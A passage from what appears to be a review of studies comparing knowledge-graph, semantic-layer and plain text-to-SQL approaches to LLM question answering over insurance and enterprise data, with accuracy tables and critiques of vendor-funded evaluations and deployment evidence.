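The two conditions differed in the query language and in how the data was described to GPT-4. In both, software ran the query and GPT-4 saw only descriptions of the data, so the benefit did not come from running the query outside the model or from putting facts in the prompt. In one SQL error, GPT-4 was asked for claim numbers and chose the column `Claim_Identifier`, although the numbers were in `company_claim_number`. A note explaining the columns might have prevented this error without a graph, but Sequeda and colleagues did not test SQL with the ontology's explanations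 added.

All three worked for data.world, which had a commercial interest in the result. data.world (2024) recommends its own data catalog, which is built on a knowledge graph, in a post about the follow-up study. In that study, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) used software to check each query against the ontology and had the model repair the faulty ones. Accuracy rose to about 72%. The system answered "I don't know" in another 8% of cases, which left about 20% wrong.

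Newer models have reduced the original gap. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, reran 11 of the 43 questions for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. In such a layer, people define measures such as total premium, the model chooses among them, and software writes the SQL. It is closer to a list of approved calculations than to a store of triples. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

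| Method | GPT-4, 2023 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, original tables | 32.7 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Semantic layer, original tables | 60.5 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| SQL, three tables added | – | 90.0 | 84.1 |
| Semantic layer, three tables added | – | 98.2 | 100 |

Giving SQL better-organized tables improved results more than switching to the semantic layer did. But a model had designed the three added tables to make all 11 questions answerable, so they suited this test unusually well. The SQL prompt also included the whole database schema, which Ganz and Perigaud note is impractical for larger databases.

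On the original tables, both newer models answered all eight questions that the semantic layer covered and none of the other three. Ganz and Perigaud argue that the layer fails with an error message, while SQL written by a model can return a plausible but wrong number. That difference would be an advantage for decisions. But their claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data is too strong, because a model can choose the wrong measure and the software will then calculate it as requested. In a smaller trial, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 87% of the covered questions correctly.

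### Results from deployed systems

None of these studies compared a company's decisions with and without the system. Tuan and Sanyal's platform has more than 650 agents in 22 industries, but they report no results from its users. Zhu and colleagues mention internal pilots without giving outcomes.

Pan and colleagues provide the most detail. During one week at a consumer manufacturer, 15 accounts ran 144 sessions with AgentOnto. All 106 requests to total or average data returned a result, compared with 84% in testing before launch. This shows that the system ran, but the results could still be wrong. In a separate test of 24 tasks, AgentOnto passed 20, then all 24 after the team added a missing rule for calculating total share across price segments. Because the team reused the same tasks, the perfect score confirms that the new rule worked but is weak evidence of how the system would handle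 new requests.
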